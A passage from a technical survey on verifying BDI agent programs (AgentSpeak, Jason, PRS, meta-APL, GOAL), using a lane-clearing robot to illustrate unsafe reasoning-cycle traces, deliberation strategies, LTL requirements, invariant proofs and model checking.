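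Bordini and Hübner left combining their rules with the message rules for future work, so a proof about a Jason agent that both handles failures and receives messages has to merge the two sets. The sets conflict over Unachieve, which posts `-!g` because the sender wants the agent to give up g. In the Jason semantics, the same event means that g has failed. If the robot had the retry plan above and both sets of rules applied literally, an operator who told it to abandon `location(robot,b)` would make it adopt that goal again. Vieira and colleagues mention that Jason has its own mechanism for dropping goals, which their rules don't cover, so the proof would also have to model that mechanism.

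## Finding where an unsafe action can arise in the reasoning cycle

The robot's move from a to b was safe because there were no cars. With cars on the road, the robot could break either half of its requirement under the same rules. The table lists six ways this can happen under the rules of Vieira and colleagues, and how each one shows up in a recorded trace.

| Hazard | What permits it | Sign in a trace | Half of the requirement at risk |
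|---|---|---|---|
| Missing plan | Rel2 | SelEv1 takes `+location(car,X)` for the robot's own lane, and Rel2 follows | staying |
| Stale context | SelInt1 and Action, which have no condition on beliefs | the belief that a car is in Z appears after Appl1 has found P3 applicable and before Action issues `move(Y,Z)` | moving |
| Stale belief | belief revision, which is outside the rules | none, unless the trace also records the road | both |
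| Goal from outside | Achieve | an intention that began with a message | both |
| Plan from outside | TellHow | T_R contains a plan that was not in the original program | both |
| Lost intention | Rel2 and Appl2 | an event leaves C_E with an intention inside it, and the intention never returns to C_I | staying |

### A car that no plan responds to

Suppose the robot is in b with no intentions when a car enters the lane. Belief revision adds `location(car,b)` and posts the matching event. P1 responds only to waste, and P2 and P3 only to goals, so Rel2 discards the event. The robot now believes that there is a car in its lane and does nothing about it. It needs a fourth plan:

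```
(P4)  +location(car,X) : location(robot,X)
                         & adjacent(X,Z) & not location(car,Z)
          <- move(X,Z).
```

P4 never applies in d, the lane with the bin, because the starting beliefs list no lane the robot can reach from there. Adding the adjacency facts in the other direction lets the robot leave d, but it also lets P3 move the robot away from its destination. If the next lane is also occupied when the agent handles the event, P4 is relevant but not applicable. Appl2 then discards the event, and the robot stays where it is even after the next lane clears.

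Even when P4 applies, the robot does not move until the intention selection function, S_I, selects the new intention. A requirement to leave an occupied lane within two cycles therefore also constrains S_I.

### A move into a lane where the robot has seen a car

The stale context can arise with only the original three plans and a second intention. Suppose waste has appeared in lane a and the robot has just picked it up under P1. Its only intention is to take the waste to d, and the operator now asks it to go to b. As before, g is `location(robot,b)` and θ is {X/b, Y/a, Z/b}. We also write k for `location(robot,d)` and W for the intention [P1: !k; drop(waste)].

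| Line | Rule | What changed | Now at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | M_In = {⟨m1, operator, Achieve, g⟩}; C_I = {W} | ProcMsg |
| 1 | Achieve | M_In = {}; C_E = {⟨+!g, ⊤⟩} | SelEv |
| 2 | SelEv1 | C_E = {}; T_ε = ⟨+!g, ⊤⟩ | RelPl |
| 3 | Rel1 | T_R = {(P2, {X/b}), (P3, {X/b})} | ApplPl |
| 4 | Appl1 | T_Ap = {(P3, θ)} | SelAppl |
| 5 | SelAppl | T_ρ = (P3, θ) | AddIM |
| 6 | ExtEv | C_I = {W, [P3: move(a,b); !g]} | SelInt |
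| 7 | SelInt1 | T_ι = W | ExecInt |
| 8 | AchvGl | C_E = {⟨+!k, W⟩}; C_I = {[P3: move(a,b); !g]} | ProcMsg |
| 9 | belief revision | ag_bs gains location(car,b); C_E gains ⟨+location(car,b), ⊤⟩ | ProcMsg |
| 10 | NoMsg | nothing | SelEv |
| 11 | SelEv1 | C_E = {⟨+!k, W⟩}; T_ε = ⟨+location(car,b), ⊤⟩ | RelPl |
| 12 | Rel2 | nothing | SelEv |
| 13 | SelEv1 | C_E = {}; T_ε = ⟨+!k, W⟩ | RelPl |
| 14 | Rel1 | T_R = {(P2, {X/d}), (P3, {X/d})} | ApplPl |
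| 15 | Appl2 | nothing | SelInt |
| 16 | SelInt1 | T_ι = [P3: move(a,b); !g] | ExecInt |
| 17 | Action | C_A = {move(a,b)}; C_I = {[P3: !g]} | ClrInt |
| 18 | ClrInt3 | nothing | ProcMsg |

On line 15 the agent finds that it can't use P3 to get to d, because it believes there is a car in b. Two lines later it orders the move into b. That move belongs to a copy of P3 that the agent chose on line 5, when b was clear, and no rule evaluates the context again. The gap between checking the context and acting could be much longer than the one cycle shown, since S_I may pass over an intention any number of times.

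The agent also loses an intention in this trace. After line 8, W exists only inside an event, which the agent discards on line 15, so the robot enters b holding waste it no longer intends to deliver. Under Jason's failure rules, the agent would post `-!k` on line 15, but line 17 would stay the same.

Adding P4 would not prevent the move. On line 12, P4 would be relevant to the car event but not applicable, because the robot is still in a. Appl2 would discard the event, and the agent would then order the move. Once the robot was in b, no new event about the car would occur to trigger P4. The program would need another plan, triggered by `+location(robot,X)` with `location(car,X)` in its context, to get the robot out of the lane after the unsafe move.

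### Missing beliefs and outside messages

If a car is in b but the sensors have not registered it, the derivation is identical to one in which b is empty. To tell the two apart, a trace must record the road as well as the agent. The rule for exchanging messages in Vieira and colleagues allows for this by listing an environment beside the agents' configurations. The environment consists of the properties that currently hold and the way actions change them. A violation then appears as an Action line in which the agent issues `move(a,b)` while the environment contains a car in b.

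Because P3 checks only for the absence of a belief about a car, every lane looks free if the sensor fails. P3 would be safer if it required a positive belief, such as `clear(Z)`, which the sensors must supply and belief revision must delete when it gets old. The robot would then stop if the sensors sent no data.

Requiring two sources can also be unsafe. In these semantics, a condition marked with two sources follows from the belief base only if both support it. This makes `clear(Z)[percept,camera]` a cautious condition, since the robot's own sensors and the roadside camera must both report that the lane is clear. But `not location(car,Z)[percept,camera]` fails only when both report a car, so the robot may go when just one of them detects it.

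Messages can affect safety in several ways. An Achieve message can't bypass P3's context, but it adds an intention, and the unsafe trace above needed two. A Tell can't remove a belief about a car. An Untell can, if its sender was the only source, and a mistaken Untell from the camera can therefore open an occupied lane. A plan that arrives by TellHow may lack the guard:

```
(P5)  +!location(robot,X) : location(robot,Y) & not (X = Y)
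                            & adjacent(Y,Z)
          <- move(Y,Z);
             !location(robot,X).
```

When the next lane is clear, P3 and P5 are both applicable and S_Ap chooses between them. If there is a car in that lane, only P5 is applicable, so the agent is certain to use the unguarded plan when the guard is needed. An agent may also request unguarded plans from other agents. Vieira and colleagues describe an extension by Ancona and others in which an agent, such as the lane robot, that has no relevant plan for an event asks other agents for theirs.

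### Testing repairs to the program

An obvious repair for the stale context is to check the lane again just before moving. Test goals in the published grammar can't contain `not`, so the check needs the positive belief:

```
          <- ?clear(Z);
             move(Y,Z);
             !location(robot,X).
```

Testing `?clear(b)` before `move(a,b)` does not guarantee that the move is safe, because the agent executes one formula per cycle. It runs the test in one cycle and the move in a later one. If belief revision replaces `clear(b)` with `location(car,b)` between the two, the agent still moves.

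The repair harms a robot that has only one intention. The original P3 checked its context and issued its move in the same cycle, so a percept that arrived between cycles could not come between the check and the move. The added test puts a cycle boundary there. If the test fails, TestGl2 posts the event `+?clear(b)`, for which there is no plan, so Rel2 discards both the event and the robot's intention.

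Marking P3 as atomic in Jason doesn't work either. The mark takes effect only once S_I selects the intention, so line 7 of the trace could still happen. After that, no other intention could run for the rest of the trip, because P3 ends with the goal of reaching the destination. P4 would have to wait even if a car entered the robot's lane on the way.

What does work is a change to S_I. Suppose S_I always returns the intention to which ExtEv or IntEv has just added a plan. The agent then executes the first formula of every plan in the cycle in which it checked that plan's context. None of the steps between ApplPl and ExecInt changes the belief base. It follows that the robot never issues `move(Y,Z)` while it believes there is a car in Z, provided that:

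- every plan that contains a move checks the lane in its context and has the move as its first formula;
- new percepts and messages reach the belief base only between cycles;
- the agent accepts no plans from outside.

This would stop the robot from acting against its beliefs, but it could still meet the same car in b. In the trace above, the agent would issue the move on line 8 and learn of the car on line 9. To prevent that, `clear(b)` has to mean that no car can reach b before the robot has finished moving and had time to react, which depends on the speed of the cars, the range of the sensors and the length of a cycle.

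The new S_I also means that if events with applicable plans keep arriving, the agent works only on the newest intention and may never return to the others. Selection is then no longer fair, and any proof that relied on fairness no longer holds.

Other languages make the check when the agent executes the action. *An Operational Semantics for a Fragment of PRS*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, gives the first formal semantics for part of the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). Its rule for executing an action requires the action's precondition to hold in the belief base at that moment. If `move(Y,Z)` had the precondition "no car in Z", the agent could not take the step on line 17 and would try another plan for the same goal if it had one.

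PRS also has "preserve" programs, which pursue a goal while monitoring a condition. The passive kind aborts the goal when the condition fails. The active kind suspends the goal, tries to restore the condition and then resumes. The robot would need the passive kind, because it can't make a car leave. Like P3's context, all of these checks use the agent's beliefs, so they also fail when the robot hasn't seen the car.

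### How the deliberation strategy changes what a program does

S_I is one part of an agent's deliberation strategy, the policy for when the agent adopts plans and which of them it advances. In *Reasoning about agent deliberation*, Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2010) analysed one small program under four such strategies. The program is written in SimpleAPL, a fragment of the agent language 3APL. Its agent is at home while it is raining, and its goals are to have breakfast and to be at work. One plan is to eat breakfast. The other is to take an umbrella if it is raining and sunglasses if not, and then walk to work. The agent can adopt either plan only while it believes it is at home.

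Under the *fully interleaved* strategy, the agent may at any point adopt a plan or execute a step of any plan it has. Under the *non-interleaved* strategy, it adopts one plan and finishes it before adopting another. Under either strategy, the agent may take its umbrella and walk to work before adopting the breakfast plan, and then it can no longer adopt that plan.

The other two strategies alternate between adopting a plan and acting. With the *single-action* version, the agent adopts one plan and then executes one step of one plan. It can adopt both plans and still leave home first, in which case the breakfast plan fails. With the *multi-action* version, the agent adopts one plan and then executes one step of every plan it has. It eats breakfast in the same round it adopts the breakfast plan, while still at home. Of the four strategies, only this one guarantees both goals.

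Alechina and colleagues prove such results in a variant of propositional dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about what holds after a program runs. A typical statement has the form

φ₀ → [ξ]φ

where φ₀ describes the starting state and ξ is a translation of the agent's program. The formula means that φ holds after every execution of ξ from that state. ξ stays the same for all four strategies, and each strategy has its own set of axioms saying when the agent may adopt a plan or take a step. To check a program under another strategy, a developer changes the axioms and leaves the translation alone. For each strategy they prove that the axioms are sound and complete, and that paths in the logical models match runs of the program.

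In the worst case, the time the method takes to check a property is triply exponential in the size of the program. The method also assumes that the agent's beliefs are always correct and its actions always succeed, so it can't represent the robot's stale beliefs. Removing that assumption would require adding the state of the environment to the models.

The other three strategies only rule out some of the runs that the fully interleaved one allows. A safety property that holds for every fully interleaved run therefore holds under all four. The lane robot doesn't have such a property to begin with, and the choice of strategy affects the two halves of its requirement differently. The table assumes that P4 is in the program, that P4 is applicable, and that percepts arrive only between rounds of adopting and acting:

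| Strategy | Can the robot learn of a car between choosing P3 and moving? | When does P4 get the robot out of a car's way? |
|---|---|---|
| fully interleaved | yes | at no guaranteed time |
| non-interleaved | no | only after the current intention has finished |
| single-action | yes | at no guaranteed time |
| multi-action | no | in the cycle in which the agent adopts P4 |

Leask and Logan's *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL* classifies Jason's default strategy, round robin, as a form of the single-action strategy. The intentions take turns, which limits how long P4 waits, but the limit grows with the number of intentions. Round robin doesn't prevent the unsafe trace, because a new intention may have to wait behind an older one, as on line 7.

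The multi-action strategy looks best for the lane robot, but it makes interference between intentions more likely. Suppose the robot has reached the bin in d, the adjacency facts cover both directions, and a car enters the lane. In one cycle, the agent issues `move(d,c)` from P4 and `drop(waste)` from P1, and the waste may land on the road.

Leask and Logan propose an adaptive strategy for such conflicts. The programmer declares the effects of each action and which effects are incompatible. In each cycle, the agent advances every intention whose next step conflicts with no other, and just one from each conflicting group. An extended version also compares the effects of one plan with the preconditions of another. This example would need the extended version, because the robot must be in d to drop the waste into the bin.

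When intentions conflict, the agent advances the one with the lowest identifier, which is an arbitrary choice. If identifiers are assigned in increasing order, the older intention runs first, and the robot drops the waste before it gets out of the car's way. A safety-critical agent would need priorities instead. The strategy also compares intentions only with each other and takes no account of the car, so it does not fix the stale context.

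### Writing the strategy in the agent's own language

A Jason programmer who wants a different S_I has to write it in Java, so a reviewer who reads only the AgentSpeak program can't tell whether the robot will behave as in the unsafe trace. *Meta-APL* (Doan, 2013) presents a language in which the agent program itself can specify this selection. Ordinary rules propose plans, and meta-rules determine which plans the agent adopts and which it advances. The meta-rules can read and change the agent's plans, including the part of each that it has not yet executed.

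In each cycle the agent senses, applies its sets of rules in order, and then executes one step of every plan that the meta-rules have scheduled. This makes a strategy short enough to inspect. For the multi-action strategy, Leask and Logan need two meta-rules beyond the definitions that all their strategies share. One adopts a plan for something that doesn't yet have one, and the other is

```
executable-intention(i), not scheduled(i) -> schedule(i)
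```

An intention is executable if it is not waiting for a subgoal. Adding a condition to this rule could also stop the agent from scheduling a move into a lane where it believes there is a car.

Doan also translated Jason and 3APL programs, along with their deliberation cycles, into meta-APL and proved each translation equivalent to the original under weak bisimulation, meaning that each can match every observable step of the other, possibly with internal steps in between. Such a translation puts the lane robot's plans and Jason's way of scheduling them into one program, which a developer can examine or change. Meta-APL had no interpreter when Doan finished the thesis, so the proofs covered the languages' formal semantics, not a running system.

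A strategy written as rules can still be wrong. In Leask and Logan's round robin, a clause selects the intention that has waited longest by comparing the cycles in which two different intentions last ran. As printed, the clause can't select an intention if it is the only one or has no record of having run. A lane robot that used the clause unchanged would adopt P3 for its first goal and never move, even if a car entered its lane.

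## Stating safety requirements and proving them from the semantics

The lane robot's requirement is still an English sentence. To prove anything about it, we need formulas that are true or false of each configuration, so we must define "believes", "desires" and "intends" in terms of the agent's data. *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages* (Bordini and Moreira, 2004) defined these terms for AgentSpeak(L), and *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) built a specification language on those definitions.

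### Attitudes as data

For an atomic formula φ, such as `location(robot,b)`, the definitions are:

```
BEL(φ)       φ is in the belief base bs

agls(⊤)    = {}
agls(i[p]) = {at} ∪ agls(i)   if the trigger of p is +!at
             agls(i)          otherwise

INTEND(φ)    φ is in agls(i) for some intention i in C_I,
             or for some event ⟨te, i⟩ in C_E

DES(φ)       ⟨+!φ, i⟩ is in C_E for some i, or INTEND(φ)
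```

The agent believes ¬φ whenever φ is missing from the belief base.

The helper function agls ("achievement goals") collects the goals that triggered the plans in a stack. INTEND checks C_E as well as C_I because an intention waiting for a subgoal is stored in an event. A goal that the agent has posted but not yet found a plan for is only a desire.

Here is how the definitions classify g, the goal `location(robot,b)`, during the robot's first trip from a to b:

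| Lines of the derivation | Where g is | BEL(g) | DES(g) | INTEND(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in an external event | no | yes | no |
| 2–5 | only in T | no | no | no |
| 6–9 | in C_I, as the trigger of P3 | no | yes | yes |
| 10–19 | in C_I, then in a suspended intention | yes | yes | yes |
| 20–23 | only in T | yes | no | no |
| 24–27 | in C_I | yes | yes | yes |
| 28 | in no event or intention | yes | no | no |

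The robot seems to lose its desire twice and then regain it because SelEv1 moves the event into T_ε, which the definitions do not include. The model that Bordini, Fisher and colleagues check avoids this problem by treating event selection and plan adoption as one indivisible step. Under the full transition rules, the problem can be avoided by evaluating the formulas only between cycles or by adding T_ε to the definitions.

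Waiting for messages or action feedback creates longer gaps. An intention waiting for another agent's reply is in M_SI, and in Jason's semantics an intention waiting for the result of an action is in C_A. Under the definitions above, a Jason robot with one intention would count as intending nothing while it waited for a movement to finish. The definitions need to cover both M_SI and C_A before they are used for such an agent.

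### From BDI formulas to linear temporal logic

The specification language also has an operator for actions, (Does l a), which is true when agent l has requested action a and a is the next action that the environment will execute. Formulas can also contain (Bel l φ), (Des l φ), (Int l φ), bare atoms about the environment, and Boolean expressions over the model's variables. Larger formulas use the usual logical connectives and the temporal operators "always" (□), "eventually" (◇), "until" and its dual, "release".

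Bordini and colleagues translate such a formula into linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of single paths that many model checkers accept. A quantifier over agents becomes a finite list of cases, since the system has a fixed set of agents. Each Bel, Des or Int applies to one atom without variables, so a lookup in one configuration settles whether it is true, and the translator replaces it with code for that lookup. For example,

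□((Does robot move(a,b)) ⇒ ¬(Bel robot location(car,b)))

becomes □(p ⇒ ¬q), where p tests whether the robot's `move(a,b)` is first in the queue of actions and q tests whether `location(car,b)` is in its belief base. The model checker never has to handle possible worlds.

This simplicity limits what a developer can write. One attitude can't contain another, so no formula says that the robot believes the camera intends something. Nor can an attitude contain a temporal operator, which excludes Rao and Georgeff's formula for single-minded commitment. The closest substitute for blind commitment is

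□((Int robot g) ⇒ ((Int robot g) U (Bel robot g)))

The lane robot can violate even this. If a car blocks the next lane while the robot is on its way to d, Appl2 discards the event along with the intention it contains, and the robot stops intending to reach d without believing it is there.

The language also omits "next". To require that the robot leave a lane within two cycles, a developer has to add a cycle counter to the model and refer to it in the formula.

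### Three requirements for the lane robot

The formulas below cover lane b. They have no variables for lanes, so a developer has to repeat each formula for lanes c and d, with the matching moves.

```
R1  □((Does robot move(a,b)) ⇒ ¬(Bel robot location(car,b)))
R2  □¬((Int robot location(robot,b)) ∧ (Bel robot location(car,b)))
R3  □((Does robot move(a,b)) ⇒ ¬location(car,b))
```

R1 requires that the robot not move into a lane where it believes there is a car. It doesn't cover cars the robot hasn't detected, so a robot with no working sensors satisfies it. Checking beliefs when the robot orders a move isn't enough to satisfy R1, because `Does` remains true until the environment executes the move. R1 fails if the robot learns of the car after ordering the move but before the wheels carry it out.

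R2 is about intentions: the robot never intends to be in a lane where it believes there is a car. In the unsafe trace from the previous section, R2 fails on line 9, when the robot learns of the car in b while still intending to go there. R1 fails only on line 17, when the robot orders the move. R2 could therefore serve as an early warning, but it misses two kinds of move:

- **Moves in plans that respond to beliefs.** P4, the plan for getting out of a car's way, has the trigger `+location(car,X)`. If the robot adopts it in b, its intention is [P4: move(b,c)], and agls returns the empty set. The robot is about to drive into c, yet by the definitions it intends nothing. If another car has entered c since the agent checked P4's context, R2 still holds.
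- **Moves through a lane on the way to another.** On a trip from a to d, every copy of P3 has the trigger `+!location(robot,d)`. The robot intends to be in d and never intends to be in b or c, although it drives through both.

While the robot picks up the waste, P1 gives the agent no intention of the first kind. When P1 posts `!location(robot,d)`, being in d becomes a desire, and it becomes an intention only once the agent adopts P3 for it. After the robot arrives and the agent clears the finished plans from the stack, P1 again gives the agent no such intention, just as the robot is about to drop the waste.

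R2 can also fail when nothing is wrong. A robot that waits in location a for a car to leave location b, while still intending to go there, violates R2 the whole time.

R3 is about the world, and it comes closest to the first half of the requirement. Its last atom has no Bel in front of it, so it should refer to the road itself, but the model checker looks for the atom among the percepts that the modeller's environment makes available to the agents. If the modeller represents a faulty sensor by leaving a car out of the percepts, the model checker misses the car too, and R3 holds even when the robot drives into that car. The modeller should keep the true positions of the cars in a separate variable and have R3 test that variable.

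A robot that never moves satisfies R1 and R3, and none of the three formulas requires it to get out of a car's way. For that, the developer could add

□((location(robot,b) ∧ location(car,b)) ⇒ ◇¬location(robot,b))

which still sets no deadline. Bordini and colleagues warn that specifications which look correct can turn out not to be, as they found with a pair of cleaning robots.

### Testing the definitions against the asymmetry thesis

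We can also ask whether the definitions fit the names "belief", "desire" and "intention". One test is Bratman's *asymmetry thesis*, which says that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one will not do it, but that it can be rational to intend it without believing that one will. For example, someone may intend to catch an early train without being sure of making it. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi summarize Rao and Georgeff's view as being that, for goals and beliefs, it is reasonable to forbid inconsistency and allow incompleteness.

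Rao and Georgeff applied this pattern to each pair of the three attitudes. Each pair has one principle that forbids inconsistency and two that allow the agent to have either attitude without the other, for a total of nine principles. Bordini and Moreira investigated which of the nine AgentSpeak(L) satisfies.

For atomic formulas, the definitions and the trip from a to b are enough to work through all nine principles. A single configuration can show that an agent may have one attitude without another, or refute a principle that forbids a combination of attitudes.

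| Pair | The first attitude to φ with the second to ¬φ (should never occur) | The first without the second (should be possible) | The second without the first (should be possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| intention, belief | occurs on line 6 | possible: line 6 | possible: line 28 |
| desire, belief | occurs on line 1 | possible: line 1 | possible: line 28 |
| intention, desire | cannot occur, because AgentSpeak has no negated goals | impossible, because INTEND implies DES by definition | possible: line 1 |

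The two violations in the first column are harmless. On line 6 the robot intends to be in b and believes that it is not in b, which is as it should be before the robot sets off. It would be irrational for the robot to intend to reach b while believing it never will, but AgentSpeak can't represent this case because its beliefs and goals are plain atoms with no tense.

Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), including Moreira, write in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* that the 2004 logic can't represent several important properties of mental states because it follows the implementation so closely. They also object that logics derived from a language's semantics don't tell a designer how to change the language so that agents have a desired property.

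Their own logic ranks possible worlds by how plausible and how desirable they are. An agent believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds and wants whatever holds in all the most desirable ones. A change of mind is an operation on these rankings, and a designer can translate it into operations on the formulas stored in a program. For instance, a designer can specify that an agent drops its intentions to achieve ¬φ when it comes to believe φ.

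Souza and colleagues also require an agent to believe the precondition of every plan it has adopted. The lane robot breaks this rule on line 9 of the unsafe trace, where it still holds a copy of P3 that it adopted when b was clear. An interpreter that enforced the rule would drop that copy before the robot moved. But P3's context also includes `location(robot,a)`, which becomes false when the robot reaches b, so the same interpreter would abandon every longer trip after one move. The rule suits Souza and colleagues' plans, which each take effect in a single step. For AgentSpeak's longer plans, a designer would have to specify which parts of the context must stay true, and for how long.

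### Proving a safety property from the transition rules

Rao claimed in 1996 that one could use his transition rules to prove safety and liveness properties of agents. Safety proofs use induction over the steps of a run. If a condition holds at the start and every rule preserves it, it holds throughout every run. Such a condition is called an *invariant*.

Suppose we want to prove that the agent never issues `move(y,z)` while it believes there is a car in z. We could try this invariant:

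*J: if the next formula of an intention in C_I is `move(y,z)`, then `location(car,z)` is not in the belief base.*

J holds at the start if there are no intentions. ExtEv and IntEv preserve it for P3, because the agent has just checked the context and no rule since then has changed its beliefs. The induction fails for belief revision, because a percept can add `location(car,b)` while [P3: move(a,b); !g] is waiting in C_I. This happened on line 9 of the unsafe trace.

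With the previous section's repair to S_I, and its three provisos about moves, percepts and outside plans, a different invariant works:

*K: whenever the agent is at ProcMsg, no intention in C_I has a move as its next formula.*

Again, K holds at the start. These are the cases that matter:

1. ExtEv or IntEv may put a plan with a move at the front into C_I. S_I selects that intention in the same cycle, and Action removes the move before the agent returns to ProcMsg.
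2. When the agent executes any other formula, it exposes the next one in the same plan. That can't be a move, because moves come first in their plans.
3. ClrInt2 removes a finished plan and the goal it achieved, which exposes the next formula of the plan below. That isn't a move either, for the same reason.
4. Belief revision changes beliefs and adds events, but it doesn't add plans to C_I. Nor do messages that the agent accepts, except that a reply can return a waiting intention, which has already executed its first formula.

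By K, the agent issues each move in the same cycle in which it adopts the plan. It checked the plan's context earlier in that cycle, and its beliefs have not changed since, so it doesn't believe there is a car in the lane. The proof doesn't require enumerating the states, and it covers runs of any length, any number of lanes and any choice of S_E and S_Ap.

Because of how Does works, R1 also needs the assumption that the environment executes each move before the agent's next belief revision. Otherwise the agent could learn of a car while a move was still in the queue.

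An invariant isn't enough to prove a liveness property, since a robot can preserve one forever without getting anywhere. To prove that the robot reaches d, we would need a quantity, such as the number of lanes still to cross, and a guarantee that it eventually decreases. That guarantee requires fair selection and an assumption about traffic, because a car parked in c would stop the robot for good.

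### A proof about two communicating agents

Vieira and colleagues give a worked liveness proof. Two agents, ag1 and ag2, are to reach a *shared belief* b, meaning that each believes b and also believes that the other does. Both have three plans for the goal `reachSharedBel(P,A)`, which is to share the belief P with agent A:

| Plan | Applicable if the agent | What the plan does |
|---|---|---|
| rsb1 | lacks `P[self]` | adds P to the agent's own beliefs, then posts the goal again |
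| rsb2 | has `P[self]` but lacks `P[A]` | sends A a Tell with P, then an Achieve asking A to share P in return |
| rsb3 | has both | nothing |

The proposition assumes that SocAcc accepts the messages and that selection is fair. If ag1 then has the goal `reachSharedBel(b,ag2)` among its events, the following should hold:

◇((Bel ag1 b[self]) ∧ (Bel ag2 b[ag1]) ∧ (Bel ag2 b[self]) ∧ (Bel ag1 b[ag2]))

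The proof applies the transition rules in order. At first ag1 does not believe b, so only rsb1 is applicable. AddBel, the rule for adding a belief, puts b[self] in ag1's belief base, which gives the first conjunct. AchvGl then posts the goal again, and rsb2 is now applicable. ag1 sends a Tell, and ag2 adds b[ag1] to its beliefs, which gives the second conjunct. ag1 then sends an Achieve, and ag2 receives the goal `reachSharedBel(b,ag1)`. Vieira and colleagues conclude that the same sequence of rules will apply to ag2, which gives the last two conjuncts by symmetry.

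ag2's case is different, though, because when it starts on its goal, it already believes b[ag1], which ag1 has told it. It runs rsb1 and adds b[self], which makes the third conjunct true. When it posts the goal again, it has both b[self] and b[ag1], so rsb3 is applicable and rsb2 isn't. Plan rsb3 does nothing, so ag2 never tells ag1 that it believes b, and the fourth conjunct stays false. The proof holds only if the Tell from ag1 is delayed until after ag2 has selected rsb2.

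The error is in the context of rsb2. An agent should send its Tell if it has not yet told the other agent, but the test for `P[A]` checks whether the other agent has told it. Each agent can instead record its own Tell in a note, `told(P,A)`. The repaired rsb2 applies if the agent has `P[self]` but not the note. The agent sends the Tell, adds the note and then sends the Achieve. The repaired rsb3 applies once the agent has both `P[self]` and the note.

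Now ag2 does run rsb2, and ag1 receives b[ag2]. The second Achieve arrives after ag1 has made its own note, so ag1 runs rsb3 and the exchange ends.

If the lane robot used the original plans to agree with the roadside camera that a lane is clear, and moved only after the camera confirmed this, it would normally wait forever. It would never move into a car's path, so checking only R1 and R3 would not reveal the mistake.

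Vieira and colleagues note that other plans could interfere, for example by deleting b before the agents share it, so they take the proof to show only that the agents *can* reach a shared belief. The formula is stronger than that, because in LTL a system satisfies ◇φ only if φ eventually holds on every run.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant would reject a step like "The same sequence of rules will apply". It is a program in which a person develops a proof while a trusted component, the kernel, checks every step. To justify this step, the author would have had to show that rsb2's context follows from ag2's beliefs, and the attempt would have failed.

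*Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to formalize a verification framework for GOAL, another agent language. Jensen knew of no earlier work that verified agents with a proof assistant. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (2001) introduced GOAL and its proof theory, and included a handwritten proof that an example program is correct. A GOAL agent has a belief base and a goal base, both made of logical formulas, and rules that permit an action when a condition on its beliefs and goals holds. Its beliefs must be consistent, and it drops a goal once it believes the goal has been achieved.

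The framework reduces statements about whole runs to statements about single actions. The latter take the form of *Hoare triples*: {φ} a {ψ} means that if φ holds before action a, then ψ holds after it. Jensen's central safety theorem concerns "φ unless ψ", which says that once φ is true, it stays true unless ψ becomes true. An agent satisfies this if and only if

{φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}

holds for every conditional action b that the agent has. If ψ is simply "false", φ can never stop being true once it holds, and it is an invariant if it also holds at the start. This is the same induction as the one for the lane robot, with a case for each action instead of each transition rule.

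For liveness, at least one action must also turn φ ∧ ¬ψ into ψ. Jensen assumes that every action is scheduled infinitely often, so the agent eventually attempts that one. A user can then chain such steps. In Jensen's example, an agent goes to a room, approaches a block, picks it up, returns to the drop zone and puts it down. Isabelle checks a proof of each step and combines the proofs into one showing that the agent eventually believes it has collected the block.

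The user supplies the basic Hoare triples as axioms. Because anything can be proved from contradictory axioms, the framework requires a proof that at least one way of updating the agent's beliefs satisfies all the triples.

This framework cannot represent the lane robot's main problem. Jensen assumes that only the agent itself can change its mental state, so no percept can report a car. A GOAL agent also evaluates an action's condition and executes the action in a single transition, so the condition cannot become false before the action executes. The framework handles only one agent at a time. It uses propositional logic, without variables, so P3 would need a separate rule for each pair of lanes.

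The formalization takes about 2,400 lines and the five-step example another 1,100. Jensen notes that such proofs can become tedious without more automation. The example is a much simplified version of a real GOAL program. Jensen had earlier outlined how to translate GOAL code into the agent logic mechanically but did not formalize that translation in Isabelle. If the translation contains a mistake, Isabelle will still accept the proof, but the proof will be about a different agent from the one that runs.

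## Translating an AgentSpeak program for a model checker

Proofs like these take an expert's time, and most developers would rather test the program. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, worked out how many test cases that would take by counting the ways a BDI program can execute.

An AgentSpeak program can be drawn as a tree in which each goal has several plans, and each plan has actions and subgoals. If a plan fails, the agent tries another plan for the same goal until one succeeds or none is left. Suppose a goal has two plans, one consisting of the action a and the other of the action b. Without retrying, the goal has two successful executions and two failed ones. With retrying, it has four successful executions, because b can succeed after a fails, and a can succeed after b fails. It still has two failed executions, one for each order in which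 both actions can fail.

The numbers grow quickly once plans have subgoals. In the programs below, every goal has two plans. Each lowest-level plan is a single action, and every other plan has two subgoals, with one action before them, one between them and one after them.

| Levels of goals | Goals | Without retrying: successful / failed | With retrying: successful / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
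| 2 | 5 | 8 / 26 | 1,024 / 1,922 |
| 3 | 21 | 128 / 614 | about 6.3 trillion / 18 trillion |

The largest of these programs has only 42 plans and 62 actions. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths. Winikoff and Cranefield also counted executions for a Daimler workflow system with 57 goals. They found 294,912 successful ones without retrying and at least 966 billion with it. Jason agents don't retry by default, so a Jason program may have far fewer executions.

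Retrying makes agents robust, but it also makes their failures hard to find by testing. Suppose a three-level program has three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, and each action fails 5% of the time. The top goal then fails in 72% of executions without retrying and in 0.81% with it. A tester will therefore rarely see a failure, even though most of the possible executions are failures.

Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, used a weaker standard than a test for every path. The tests together need only take every branch at least once, and 141 tests are enough for the program with 21 goals. But an agent's behaviour depends on what it has already done, which branch coverage does not account for. Tests of the lane robot could take every branch of P3 without a car ever arriving between the check and the move. Neither the count of paths nor the count of tests for branch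 coverage includes the interleaving of intentions, which made the unsafe trace possible.

### Making the program finite

A model checker can cover far more executions than a tester because many executions pass through the same states, and it needs to explore each state only once. In *Model Checking AgentSpeak*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) showed how to check AgentSpeak programs with an existing model checker, Spin. They defined AgentSpeak(F), a finite-state version of the language, and translated it into Promela, Spin's input language.

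The user has to set nine bounds. The last column gives values for the lane robot with its original three plans, at most one piece of waste and at most one car per lane.

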